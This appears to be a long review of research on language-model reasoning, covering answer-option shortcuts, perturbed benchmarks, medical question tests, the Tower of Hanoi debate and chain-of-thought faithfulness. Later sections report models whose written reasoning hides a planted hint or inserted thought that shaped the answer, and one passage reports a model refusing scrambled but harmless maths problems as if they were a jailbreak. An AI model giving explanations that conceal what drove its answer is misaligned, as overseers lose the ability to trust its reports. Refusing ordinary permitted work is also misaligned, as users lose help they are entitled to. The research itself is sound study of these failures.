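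Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, did not fit the pattern. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, and with the full text it did better on ANLI than on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because this result comes from a single model and 400 items per task, and because they could not correct Grok's scores for a preferred label. On the new items, Grok also kept more when the MNLI-style cues were present, as the other models did. The researchers leave open whether reasoning models in general escape the contrast between MNLI and ANLI.

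Knowledge can also make up for missing information. The team tested five of the models on BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions that come with evidence from research papers. Without the evidence, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. The wording of the questions offered few clues, so the models had probably learned many of the answers in training.

### Answering without seeing the question

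In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. All of the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions on which guessing would get about 25%.

Some of these successes came from crude shortcuts. In one case, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. This was correct, because the hidden question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a kitchen item that was also correct, Gemini picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

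Other successes required more skill. In many of its written explanations, a model guessed the missing question and then answered it. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of these cases when the model chose the right option, and in 9% when it chose a wrong one. Some of the questions may have been in the training data, but none of the guesses matched the original word for word. Working out a likely question from four possible answers is a kind of abductive reasoning, though not the kind the exam was meant to test.

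Balepur and colleagues also tested each model with and without reasoning before it answered. Reasoning raised scores in at least 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the full question, but in 15 when they saw only the answer options.

Medical exams have the same weakness. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B typically scored 40% to 50% when shown only the four answer options. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 35.6% overall without the questions, but the best score in medical ethics was 46.8%. Ethics options often contain phrases such as "informed consent", which sound right whatever the question is.

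These experiments measure how often a model picks the right answer when given only the options, but they do not show that it ignores the question when it has one. On ARC and MMLU, scores were much higher with the full question, so the options alone cannot explain most of the performance.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

The best-known early experiments in mathematics were based on the GSM8K word problems. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty. Some model families scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that contamination was part of the reason. But even the models with the largest drops solved many of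 the new problems, so they had done more than memorize answers.

Later that year, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated many versions with different names and numbers. They called the result GSM-Symbolic. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, but a much larger effect appeared when the team added a detail that did not matter. One of their altered problems goes roughly as follows:

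| | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
| Altered | The same, but five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. | 190 |

Several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding details like this lowered scores by up to 65 points. This is strong evidence that those models were partly following a habit of using every number in the problem, which usually works because nearly every number in a school problem matters.

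Counterfactual tasks go further by changing a rule that people normally take for granted. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) describes experiments by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, who asked GPT-4, Claude and other models to add in unfamiliar number bases. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 7 + 2 makes 0 with 1 to carry, and so does 2 + 6 + 1 in the next column.

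The models were good at addition in base 10 and much worse in other bases. They also did no better than chance at judging whether chess moves were legal when the pieces started in slightly different positions. A general method of addition would need only a small adjustment for base 9, whereas the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found inside Llama3-8B would mostly give wrong answers. But people would also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, because they have memorised sums in base 10. The experiment shows that the models' skill depended on the tasks being in their familiar form, but not that the models had memorised individual answers.

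Changing the numbers in a problem still lowers some newer models' scores. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) replaced the numbers in GSM8K problems with new, mostly small ones. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B fell by between 12 and 26 points.

Those figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers altered only problems that a model had already solved, so its score could fall but not rise. Software wrote the new versions and calculated their answers with little human checking, so some may contain mistakes. On two sets of simpler word problems, most scores stayed near or above 98% after the same kind of change, so the new numbers alone were not an obstacle there, although they may have been in problems with more steps.

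### Scrambled text and typing errors

Changing the numbers in a problem can make the arithmetic harder. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided this by keeping the mathematics the same and changing how the text was presented. They rewrote problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions in 13 ways. Some versions reversed the order of the words, some alternated the words of two different problems, and some laid the text out in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to decode any version that needed it. A short program could recover every original exactly, so no information was missing.

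Across the 13 versions, two of the three leading commercial models had small average losses, 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had average losses of up to 54%, and some scored zero on certain versions.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that the scrambled text triggered its safety filters by resembling an attempt to get around its restrictions. Anyone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that Claude was about as bad at this kind of reasoning as the weakest open models.

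The open models' failures are also hard to attribute to weak mathematical reasoning. Many of the disguises break words into single letters, so the model has to piece the problem together from unfamiliar tokens. When the text of a problem ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems and Qwen3-30B solved 16%. When the same text ran up and down the columns, Gemini's score fell to 65% and Qwen's to about 1%. Qwen may have been able to do the mathematics but not to recover the question. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, so some models may have used up their tokens while still decoding the problem.

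To remove decoding from the test, the researchers gave the models several ordinary problems in a single prompt and scored only the last one. Open-weight models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters did worse on that problem than when it was the only one in the prompt. In the models whose internal activity the researchers examined, the middle and later layers directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier, irrelevant problems. This might explain the errors, but the measurement doesn't prove that it caused them.

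Ordinary typing errors can do more harm than elaborate disguises. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in 10% of the words on four benchmarks and recorded these average scores for GPT-5.4:

| GPT-5.4 setting | Original text | Neighbouring key pressed | Two letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 91% | 82% | 86% |
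| With reasoning | 91% | 76% | 82% |

Oddly, a model that can unscramble a whole competition problem loses 15 points to typos. One possible reason is that a typo can destroy information. A reader can easily correct "reaspn", but if a typo turns 16 into 17, nobody can recover the original number, and the original answer is no longer correct. Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures on GSM8K. Damaged numbers do not explain why reasoning made GPT-5.4 more vulnerable. Given that result, we should not assume that reasoning models are more robust to every kind of change.

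### Removing the right answer from medical questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions. The patient and the symptoms were the same as before, so the researchers expected a model that reasoned about them to keep its score. All six models did worse:

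| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

Scores dropped least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of pattern matching, and some of the models probably did recognise answers they could not have worked out. But the altered questions are also harder in one respect. On the original exam, a candidate can choose the most plausible of four options without being sure of it, but to choose "None of the other answers", they have to be confident that the other three are all wrong.

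Models also seem to choose "None of the above" too rarely. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* tested models on images of the bladder. When "None of the above" was correct, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it at most 27% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 chose it 46% of the time when given no solved examples. A model could largely identify the diagnosis and still pick the closest listed answer.

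Newer models have the same difficulty. Cocchieri and colleagues made a similar substitution in three sets of medical questions. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B scored between 55% and 64% on this version and above 80% on all the others, including one without answer options. The models were set to low or medium reasoning effort, so they might have scored higher with more.

In October 2026, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* tested models on 70 cases, 18 of which had no correct diagnosis among the listed options. When the researchers added "None of the above", GPT-6 Luna chose it in only four of those 18 cases. Only two of the other models ever chose it in those cases, and one of them also chose it in most of the cases where a listed diagnosis was correct. Eighteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the weakness matters in practice because a patient's condition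 may not be among the diagnoses being considered.

Removing the answer options altogether has given conflicting results. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 medical questions. The average score fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. But the three larger models in Cocchieri and colleagues' study scored above 80% without options.

Much of this difference probably comes from how each study handled the questions. A question such as "Which of the following is the best next step?" may have several acceptable answers when no options are listed. Cocchieri and colleagues rewrote the questions to make sense without options, left out those that could not be rewritten this way, and matched each free answer to the closest original option where possible. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all the questions and compared each answer with the official one.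 The 31-point drop they found therefore reflects both the models' dependence on the options and the ambiguity of some questions.

They also tested for contamination by giving the models only the options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best model succeeded 27% of the time and the weakest 9%. A model could succeed by recalling the question or by guessing it, as in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, so these figures don't show how much the models had memorised.

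With the options available, the models were on average only 7.4 points less accurate on questions they could not reconstruct than on those they could. Questions that a model answered correctly but could not reconstruct made up 56% to 71% of the total. Memorisation may have raised the scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to account for most of the right answers.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models fail completely once problems become complex enough. The team tested the models on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of discs, but N discs take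 at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

Apple researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models solved small puzzles and did better than ordinary models on medium-sized ones, but their accuracy fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving abilities.

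Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that the models had to list every move. The solution for 15 discs would take about 164,000 tokens even at five tokens per move, but the limit was 64,000. Some models had written that they were cutting the list short for this reason. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves instead, several models wrote a correct one.

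Lawsen also found a mistake in another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people, but the Apple team had scored every attempt at these unsolvable versions as a failure.

The mistake invalidates the results on those versions of River Crossing. The argument about output length is weaker, because models already had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, where the 255-move solution fits easily within the limit. The successful programs are not very strong evidence either. Textbooks commonly use the Tower of Hanoi to teach programming, so the models could have recalled the code.

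Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models they tested still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it a few moves at a time. On River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

As with exact-match scoring, one wrong move makes the whole solution wrong, so the failure may look more abrupt than it was. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 255 moves about 77% of the time, 1,023 moves about 36% of the time, and 32,767 moves practically never. The experiments are good evidence that those models could not reliably carry out a long procedure without a tool. That is a real limitation, but someone who understands the puzzle perfectly would probably also make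 a mistake in a thousand moves.

### How much does a lower score prove?

People fail altered questions too. In a well-known French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school children that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children calculated an answer from the two numbers. Like the models that subtracted the small kiwis, they had learned that solving a school problem means calculating with the numbers given. Few people would conclude from this that the children could not reason at all.

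Experts can be misled in a similar way. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) used 100 medical questions designed to trigger a familiar but wrong response. In one, a patient who takes blood thinners has become less alert, which normally suggests bleeding in the brain and the need for a scan. But this patient was born without a brain, so the right answer is to gather more information.

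Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 75%, and three other reasoning models did about as well as the physicians. Most models that did not reason before answering did much worse. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude was reliably right on 55%. Five physicians are a small comparison group, but their scores show that a model can miss a third of such questions and still match trained doctors. Without similar figures for people, it is hard to judge whether the drops Bedi and colleagues found were unusually large.

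If a model scores lower on the changed questions, its ability applies less widely than the original score suggested. To attribute the drop to poor reasoning, researchers have to rule out refusals, output limits, missing information and questions without a correct answer. Each of these affected, or may have affected, at least one of the experiments above.

The share of altered questions a model still gets right also matters. DeepSeek-R1 lost nine points when Bedi and colleagues removed the correct options, but it still answered 84% of the altered questions correctly. Memorising the original answers would not have helped, because they were no longer among the options. GPT-4o answered only 49% correctly, which makes it much more plausible that it had relied on recognising the right option.

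For the strongest recent models, the best evidence of robustness is in mathematics, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many disguised AIME problems as ordinary ones. It would be wrong to assume, without new tests, that these models share the failures found in 2023 and 2024. But GPT-5.4's score also fell by up to 15 points when questions contained typing errors, and GPT-6 Luna usually failed to notice that the right diagnosis was missing. Robustness to one kind of change therefore doesn't reliably predict robustness to another.

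## Are the written reasoning steps sound, and do they produce the answer?

A chain of thought can mislead a reader in two ways. Its steps can be wrong even though the answer is right, or they can be correct but play no part in producing the answer. Suppose a model has to find 15% of 80, which is 12.

A model can reach the right answer through flawed steps. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which the model should multiply 80 by 0.15, which is 12. The model instead writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then gives the product as 12 when it is 16, so the two mistakes cancel out.

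A model can write sound reasoning steps for an answer it has already chosen. Suppose a prompt asks for 15% of 80 and mentions that a professor thinks the answer is 12. The model adopts this answer, then writes that 10% of 80 is 8 and 5% is 4, which makes 12. Every step is correct, but if the prompt had given the professor's answer as 14, the model would have answered 14 and written an argument for that instead.

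Checking the steps is enough to detect the first problem, but detecting the second takes an experiment on the model.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, found a way to check a model's steps automatically. They generated short logic questions about invented categories. In a version with real categories, the prompt includes the facts that every cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, and carnivores are mammals, along with several others. The model must then decide whether it is true that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. The invented versions replace "cat" and "carnivore" with words such as "wumpus", so a model can't recall the answer from its training.

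A program translated each sentence the model wrote into formal logic and checked whether it followed from earlier ones and was useful to the proof. For example, once the model has established that Fae is a carnivore, it can validly conclude that Fae is a mammal, but this doesn't help to show that Fae is not herbivorous.

The only model to beat chance was the most capable version of InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. On invented questions that needed five steps, 93% of its steps were valid under the one rule of inference the questions required, and about 6% were invalid. Failed proofs usually first went wrong at a step that was valid but unhelpful. The longer the model stayed off track, the less likely it was to return to the proof. Its main weakness was therefore planning a proof rather than making single inferences.

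Accuracy on five-step questions also fell to chance when the prompt listed the facts in the reverse of the order the proof needed. Mondorf and Plank describe a similar result from Chen and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 and Gemini Pro had trouble when the premises came in an unhelpful order. InstructGPT did much better with real categories, where it could skip steps by using what it already knew.

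The questions were true-or-false, so a model could have got half of them right by guessing. Yet across 48 experiments, the share of right answers closely tracked the share of valid proofs when Saparov and He counted proofs that skipped steps as valid. On this test, a high score was a fair sign of valid reasoning. One reason may be that the researchers added distracting sentences to remove shortcuts, which most benchmarks do not do. The test was narrow, with a single rule of inference and at most five steps.

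### Examples with invalid working still help

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether the worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt teach the model how to reason. They replaced the working in every example with nonsense.

In one example, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The correct working adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version instead works out that the sister had 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to make 45, and subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to reach 39. InstructGPT got these scores on GSM8K with different kinds of example:

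| Examples in the prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid working | 48.5% |
| Invalid working | 39.5% |
| Working in a jumbled order | 23.1% |
| Working unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

Examples with invalid reasoning therefore produced most of the benefit. When the model reached a right answer after seeing them, its own steps were almost always valid and looked just like those it wrote after seeing valid examples. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had already learned to reason this way during pre-training, and that the examples mainly prompted it to put its steps in order and keep them relevant to the question. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) later found that invalid examples had even less effect on newer models, barely changing the scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

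### How often do right answers have flawed steps?

Advani tested three small open models on school mathematics, science questions, and questions that require combining several facts. The models wrote numbered steps, and three other language models graded each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed, and 0 if wrong. Advani called a response flawed if its steps averaged less than 0.8. By this standard, 50% of Mistral-7B's right answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

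On GSM8K, an average of 55% of the three models' correct answers had flawed reasoning, far more than the two in 50 that Wei and colleagues had found for LaMDA. LaMDA solved few of the problems, probably the easier ones, which may explain part of the difference. Advani's cutoff probably explains more of it. A two-step response with one partly flawed step averages 0.75, which is low enough to fail. The graders' agreement was also only 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The study is good evidence that small models often make mistakes on the way to a right answer, but the rate depends heavily on how a flaw is defined.

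Most of the flaws were errors of calculation or fact rather than logic. Advani sorted a sample of flawed steps by hand. In the models' ordinary responses, 60% were wrong calculations or misused numbers and facts, 25% contained invented information, and 14% were invalid inferences.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, calculated a different rate, the share of responses with a detected failure that still ended in the right answer. They tested 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to detect failures such as invalid inferences, factual errors and skipped steps. Reasoning models had a higher rate than ordinary models on a set of mathematical problems (41% against 18%), but a lower one on a test of logical reasoning (11% against 25%).

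When a model recovers by correcting an earlier mistake, its final argument may be sound, but the response still counts as containing a failure. The 41% therefore combines successful corrections with answers that were right by accident.

Nyandwi and colleagues also found that a response can look careful without being more reliable. Reasoning models expressed doubt much more often than ordinary ones, but among the text-only models, responses that expressed doubt were right 14 percentage points less often than those that didn't. Much of this gap probably arose because models express doubt on hard questions. When the researchers compared eight responses to the same question from one small reasoning model, those that expressed doubt were right about as often as the others.

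Neither study tested a leading commercial model, so these rates should not be applied to the models that now solve research problems.

### Judging a solution by its answer

Both studies used language models as graders, but Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* that reasoning models often approve a bad argument if its final answer is right.

The researchers took mathematical problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning without changing the answer. In some cases, they shuffled the steps or deleted an essential one. In others, they removed from the problem a fact that the solution used, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3. The researchers told the models to deduct marks for such flaws, so any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

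All nine models solved about 95% or more of the original problems. They also graded solutions well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. But when a damaged solution still had the right answer, OpenAI's o1 caught only 25% of the flaws, GPT-5 caught 52%, and Claude Fable 5 did best with 83%. The models caught most of the circular arguments, but many struggled with shuffled steps, and all were bad at noticing missing steps.

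For comparison, 195 people solved 81% of a set of easier problems and correctly graded 75% of the damaged solutions. They were much worse than the models at solving problems, but nearly as good at judging solutions as at producing them. Their grading was close to chance when a solution was missing a step, but people often skip steps when they explain something, and a grader could reasonably accept a solution whose gap is easy to fill.

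One of the published examples is also debatable. In the problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with the equation t + 2t = 60. This reading was too generous because the solution doesn't contain the equation, but it had some basis because the solution does mention that 20 and its double add up to 60.

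Sun and colleagues read what the models wrote while grading to find out why they missed the flaws. The models often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answers matched. Some noticed something odd in a step and invented a justification for it. In four open models that had approved damaged solutions, the researchers also replaced the internal activity at the final answer with activity from an answer that was too high by one. This changed the verdict in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

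This confirms that the right answer helped the bad argument pass. It doesn't show that the models ignored the steps, because any grader who missed the flaw should also reject the solution once its answer is wrong.

Giving models the correct answer does not seem to help them find bad steps. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well four smaller commercial and open models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, found errors in written solutions. Without the answer, the models classified 70% to 82% of steps correctly and identified the first error 58% to 66% of the time. Providing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

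Language models that grade reasoning may therefore miss flaws when the answer is right, and these are the cases Advani counted. The true rate of such cases could be higher than the graders reported, but the strict cutoff inflates Advani's figure. Human graders would be needed to establish which effect is larger.

The results also bear on whether the models understand the solutions they write. A person who can solve a problem can usually tell when someone else's solution is out of order. GPT-5 could solve nearly all the problems, but it did not reliably recognise bad arguments, missing almost half of the flaws.

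### Planting a hint

Testing whether the steps produced the answer is harder, because nobody can write out a model's internal process and compare it with the text. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains that this process may be too complex to determine. Researchers therefore introduce a known influence. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written steps mention the hint.

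*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put biased examples in the prompt. The models' answers followed the bias, but their written steps gave other reasons.

Reasoning models have the same problem, but estimates of its size vary. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the answers it influenced, while Chen and colleagues (2025) found 39% for the same model. The newer study used more explicit hints and counted more kinds of wording as an acknowledgement, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in between. A rate from one study is therefore a poor measure of how faithful a model is in general. Even at the higher rate, the written steps left out a known cause of about a quarter of the influenced answers.

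A reader who sees only the final explanation may miss even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the private reasoning of open models with the answers they then gave, and found that the two differed in whether they acknowledged the hint at rates of 39% to 72%, depending on the type of hint. Longer reasoning did not make these differences less common.

An explanation that omits the hint is harder to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such an explanation can still be faithful, because it may be incomplete rather than false. Someone who chooses a flat for its price, size and view, but mentions only the price and size, has not invented those reasons. Similarly, a model's answer might depend partly on its written working and partly on the professor's opinion.

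A hint can also affect the answer by changing the reasoning steps. The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that a model repeatedly chooses what to consider next as it writes, and a hint can bias each choice slightly. The model may then write a plausible argument with no obvious gap. The steps in that argument would have produced the answer, but the model would have written different steps without the hint. The argument may still be unsound, because a model that looks only for evidence for the hinted answer can make a weak case seem strong.

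Models can give misleading reasons without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of questions whose answers had to be consistent. For instance, if a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, it should answer no when the rivers are swapped. Models sometimes gave contradictory answers and justified both. At least one answer in each such pair is wrong, so at least one of the justifications must be unsound.

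### Cutting off and corrupting the steps

Lanham and colleagues interfered with the steps directly. They gave a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model questions from eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 chains of thought per question, typically about four sentences long. They cut each chain off after each successive sentence, much as Yu and colleagues later did with puzzles, and recorded how often the model's answer changed.

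The results varied greatly between tests. The third column below gives roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the points at which they cut the chain:

| Test | Accuracy without and with steps | Answers changed by cutting the steps |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28%, 43% | 44% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42%, 43% | 26% |
| MMLU | 68%, 71% | 12% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71%, 66% | 12% |
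| ARC Easy (school science) | 96%, 96% | 2% |

On the school science questions, the model almost always reached its answer before writing an explanation. Its algebra answers depended much more on the written steps.

In a second experiment, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. One question was what percentage of a people called Huhulians own at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the working, the model evidently used the altered number, because it calculated 6%. That was not one of the options, and the model then chose another wrong one. The tests ranked in nearly the same order as in the first experiment.

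The content of the steps seems to be what helped, because two further checks ruled out other explanations. Replacing the steps with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come just from the extra computation a model gets by writing more text before it answers. Rewording the steps made little difference, so the benefit did not depend on information hidden in the exact choice of words.

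A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning steps even when the steps don't make the answers more accurate. On LogiQA, cutting the steps changed many answers, but writing them raised accuracy by only one point. On HellaSwag, the steps made the model less accurate. In such cases, the steps evidently changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as the reverse, or more often.

### Inserting reasoning for a wrong answer

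Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, went further by inserting a whole argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. Their benchmark has 7,186 questions in seven areas, from programming to law. They tested 12 open reasoning models and used only cases where the inserted argument contradicted the model's own reasoning.

A model had to meet two conditions, consistency and causal influence, to count as faithful. Consistency meant that its reasoning, explanation and final answer had to support the same conclusion, unless it identified the error in the earlier reasoning and explained the change. Causal influence meant that the inserted argument had to change either the conclusion of the model's later reasoning or its final answer.

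By this definition, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Larger models were not always more faithful: Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73% of cases and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 28%. Average faithfulness was lowest for programming (24%) and mathematics (28%), and highest for legal decisions (70%).

Most of the failures were inconsistencies. Typically, the reasoning contained an argument for one answer and the model gave another without explaining why. Han and colleagues call some of these silent corrections, and suggest they are common in mathematics because one uncorrected error usually makes the result wrong. In law, however, a model can follow the inserted argument to a different but defensible conclusion.

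Silent corrections are bad explanations, but they can come from good reasoning. A mathematician who finds a wrong line in their notes might ignore it and solve the problem again. The second condition is stricter. The published formula counts a model as unfaithful even if it openly identifies the inserted mistake and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. The 49.7% therefore means that in about half the cases the models did not respond to someone else's bad argument in the way the definition requires, not that they made up half of their explanations after choosing an answer.

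For the same reason, a model that follows the inserted argument to a wrong answer passes both conditions, so it counts as faithful even though it is wrong. Han and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy and faithfulness after allowing for differences between models and tasks, so a high accuracy score does not show that a model's answers follow from its steps.

For each of two small models, Han and colleagues compared versions that had the same pre-training but different later training. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, MiMo-7B was faithful in 60% of cases and Olmo-3-7B in 61%. When the developers added reinforcement learning, these figures fell to 46% and 51%. The researchers suspect that the reward caused the drop, because it depends mainly on the final answer and the format.

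Short insertions can have a strong effect too. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) added thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" to models' reasoning on questions where the expected item normally appeared in more than 99% of answers. The models then often left that item out, so the text of their reasoning affected their answers. But they rarely acknowledged this. Qwen3-235B did so in only 17.9% of cases when the inserted thought was extreme. A model's later explanation of its answer can therefore be unreliable even when its earlier reasoning did produce that answer.

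### Tasks that are too hard without the steps

One reply to these results is that many of the tests were too easy. A model has to use the written steps only when it can't answer a question immediately; otherwise, its answer needn't depend on them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes an argument of this kind in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model plan or keep track of intermediate results, rather than as an account of how the model thinks.

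Lanham and colleagues gave models of several sizes addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each, and compared the answers with and without written steps. At any given model size, the steps changed the answer more often on harder problems, and at any given difficulty, they changed it less often in larger models. On seven of the eight multiple-choice tests, the steps also changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little from the steps, much as Wei and colleagues had found with other small models.

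Yu and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion, because answers came to depend more on the written steps for the puzzles where training had raised accuracy most.

This evidence supports the reply, but only for a limited sense of faithfulness. The addition experiment measured whether the steps changed the answer. This shows that the model used the steps, but not that they included everything that influenced the answer. A model could need written steps for a long calculation and still leave out a hint that affected how it set up the problem. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning.

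How well written steps show the way a model reached a correct answer depends on both the model and the question. A large model's steps for 15% of 80 are weak evidence of how it got 12, because it could probably have given that answer without them. Its steps for adding sixteen three-digit numbers are much better evidence, though the same steps would be weaker evidence from a later model that could do the sum without writing anything down.

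## What do training for reasoning and machine-checked proofs establish?

Training that rewards right answers has made reasoning models far better at problems with checkable answers, but their reasoning can still contain unsound steps. A machine-checked proof is stronger evidence of sound reasoning because a program verifies every step.

### Rewards for right answers

The method that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero compares each attempt at a problem with the rest of its group. In the simplest version, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The method then gives each attempt an "advantage", using a formula that Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*:

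advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

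If the model succeeds more often when it checks its work or abandons a bad approach, training reinforces those habits. But because the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, training can also reinforce unsound steps.

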